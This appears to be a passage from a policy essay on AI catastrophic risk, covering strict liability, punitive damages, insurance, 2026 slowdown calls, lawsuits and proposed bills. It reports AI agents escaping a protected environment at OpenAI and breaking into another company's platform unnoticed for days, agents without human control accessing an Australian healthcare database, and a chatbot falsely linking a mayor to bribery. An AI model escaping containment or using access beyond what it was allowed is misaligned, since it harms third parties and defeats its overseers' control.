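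American law generally requires victims to prove negligence, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal. He would replace this requirement with strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can expect to pay only $5 million, half a percent of the expected damage. If the disaster kills everyone, it pays nothing. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which nobody could be compensated.

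Weil proposes charging companies for these disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident occurs. Suppose the same model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same flaw. If a court would then add $10 billion to the damages, the company can expect to pay $1 billion on average, which gives it a reason to prevent the catastrophe. If the chance were only 1 in 1,000, the court would have to add $1 trillion for the same effect, twice what the company is worth. Weil concedes that his scheme would not work well where minor accidents of this kind are rare.

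In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's online platform. OpenAI did not notice for days. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Weil has this kind of accident in mind. Ordinary damages would be small, but under his scheme a court would also charge for the risk of a catastrophe. The court would first have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and experts disagree enormously about this.

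Insurance could help with accidents too large for one company to pay for. In a 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposed requiring developers of more dangerous models to carry more insurance. But Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe.

Nuclear power had the same problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how the United States solved it in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor operators became strictly liable, but their private insurance covered only the first $50 million to $65 million, and the government backed claims above that. The arrangement got reactors built by moving the cost of the worst accidents to taxpayers. Tran warns that a similar scheme for AI could let companies keep the profits while the public pays for the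 losses.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation, and says that obeying safety laws should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. A careful company would owe nothing for an accident, so victims would bear more of the harm than under Weil's proposal.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

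People in the race model would behave this way if they could talk to each other. They would want everyone to slow down, but none would want to go first. The employees gave up little by signing, however, so their signatures are better evidence of what they believe than of what they would sacrifice.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which a company can do alone. But he said that limiting the speed of development would need coordination between companies and eventually between governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

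In the November essay, Anthropic's CEO described further sacrifices by the company. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their behavior. It would also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to research how to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also far short of a year or two. He still opposes a pause in development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

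Anthropic told investors something similar. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company won't slow development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes such statements as a plea from companies that don't trust themselves or each other. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb fixed costs that would crush smaller ones. A rule that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion,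 but half the revenue of one that brings in $100 million.

The charge is plausible, since American CFC makers also wanted limits on their competitors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A rule that delays every company equally keeps the leader in front. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and releases, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next. These rules would mostly burden the largest companies. The six-week delay put Anthropic at some disadvantage and bound no other company, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to hurt competitors. Fear of catastrophe and hope of commercial advantage could both have influenced the proposals, and no one outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

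On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly, and cites Anthropic's warning about insurance.

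Two months earlier, four subscribers had sued several of the same companies for the opposite reason. Tanaka (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI down at the expense of paying customers. Customers would also bear part of the burden of a slowdown, because they would get better models later. The suit also shows that competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, can hinder the cooperation that would help in the race model. Amodei acknowledges that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination.

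So far the government has mostly relied on promises. In September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They will pay for the auditors, but the promise does not make them liable for harm.

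Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so developers would bear the cost of waiting. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and would probably cost developers less. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers pay for the harm itself. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, although a bankrupt company could not pay.

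### Could the United States gain by slowing down alone?

Every company in the nonprofits' suit is American, so the United States could slow much of the world's frontier AI development by itself. It would also lose more income from a slowdown than most countries would. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and would get only a small share of the benefit, but as with CFCs, that could be enough to justify acting if the cost is low.

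The slowdown discussed earlier, which would cost Americans 1% of their income for ten years, is worth it to them if it lowers their own risk of death by more than 0.085 percentage points. If a slowdown by every country that develops frontier AI would lower that risk by one point, the United States would gain by acting alone if it achieved more than 8.5% of the reduction. If the joint slowdown would lower the risk by only 0.1 points, the United States would have to achieve more than 85% of the reduction. EPA projected that American cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals alone would bring the country 38% of the ozone treaty's benefit. If an American AI slowdown also achieved 38% of the joint benefit, it would be worth its cost if a joint slowdown lowered the risk by at least 0.22 points.

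So a slowdown could still be worthwhile if rivals cancelled some of its benefit, but it could also fail even if they didn't cancel all of it. Unlike cutting CFCs, slowing down American AI companies could raise the risk, if a less careful foreign developer overtakes them. Each pound of CFCs that Americans didn't release meant a pound less in the air, whatever other countries thought. The cost estimate also leaves out any military or political power that the United States would lose.

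According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears that doing so would make the country less able to compete with China. How much a slowdown would help China depends on how long it lasts. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could wait three months and still lead, but not two years. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that Amodei supports bills to keep advanced chips out of China, which could extend that lead.

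American restraint might also slow other countries down. Amodei admits that a company at the front accelerates the whole field. If foreign developers learn from American models, they may progress more slowly when there are fewer new ones. Nobody has measured this effect, so it is hard to say whether the United States could do for AI what it could have done for ozone. The United States could probably delay briefly with little risk of losing its lead. A delay of one or two years, which Amodei thinks would help most, would be much safer with China's agreement. The two governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

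### Countries that are exposed without a say

Australia has about 0.3% of the world's people and none of the companies in the nonprofits' suit. It would share fully in an AI catastrophe but can't order an American company to delay a model. According to the nonprofits' complaint, AI agents acting without human control have already gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australians are in a similar position to people who live downstream of a Brazilian county line, except that no higher government has authority over both Australia and the United States.

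Tran argues that such cases will become more frequent because companies build, adapt and use AI systems in different countries. Suppose a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. The patients may be able to sue the local firm, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer owes them anything. Many countries that use foreign models also lack the experts to inspect them. When ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal, he considered suing OpenAI but did not.

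These countries might not vote for a slowdown if they could, because under Jones's formula poorer people should accept more risk in return for faster growth. But they have no say, so they can't demand caution or object to too much of it.

Large markets have some influence as customers, but a small country has less to bargain with. Tran notes that the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, may affect rules elsewhere. Tran also considers international compensation funds modeled on those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, but doubts that governments competing over AI would readily agree to binding rules.

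Britain is seeking such an agreement on safety. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, an American-owned company in London, endorsed the idea, according to VandeHei and Allen. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The list does not include compensation, so people harmed by a foreign model would still have to find a court willing to hear their case.
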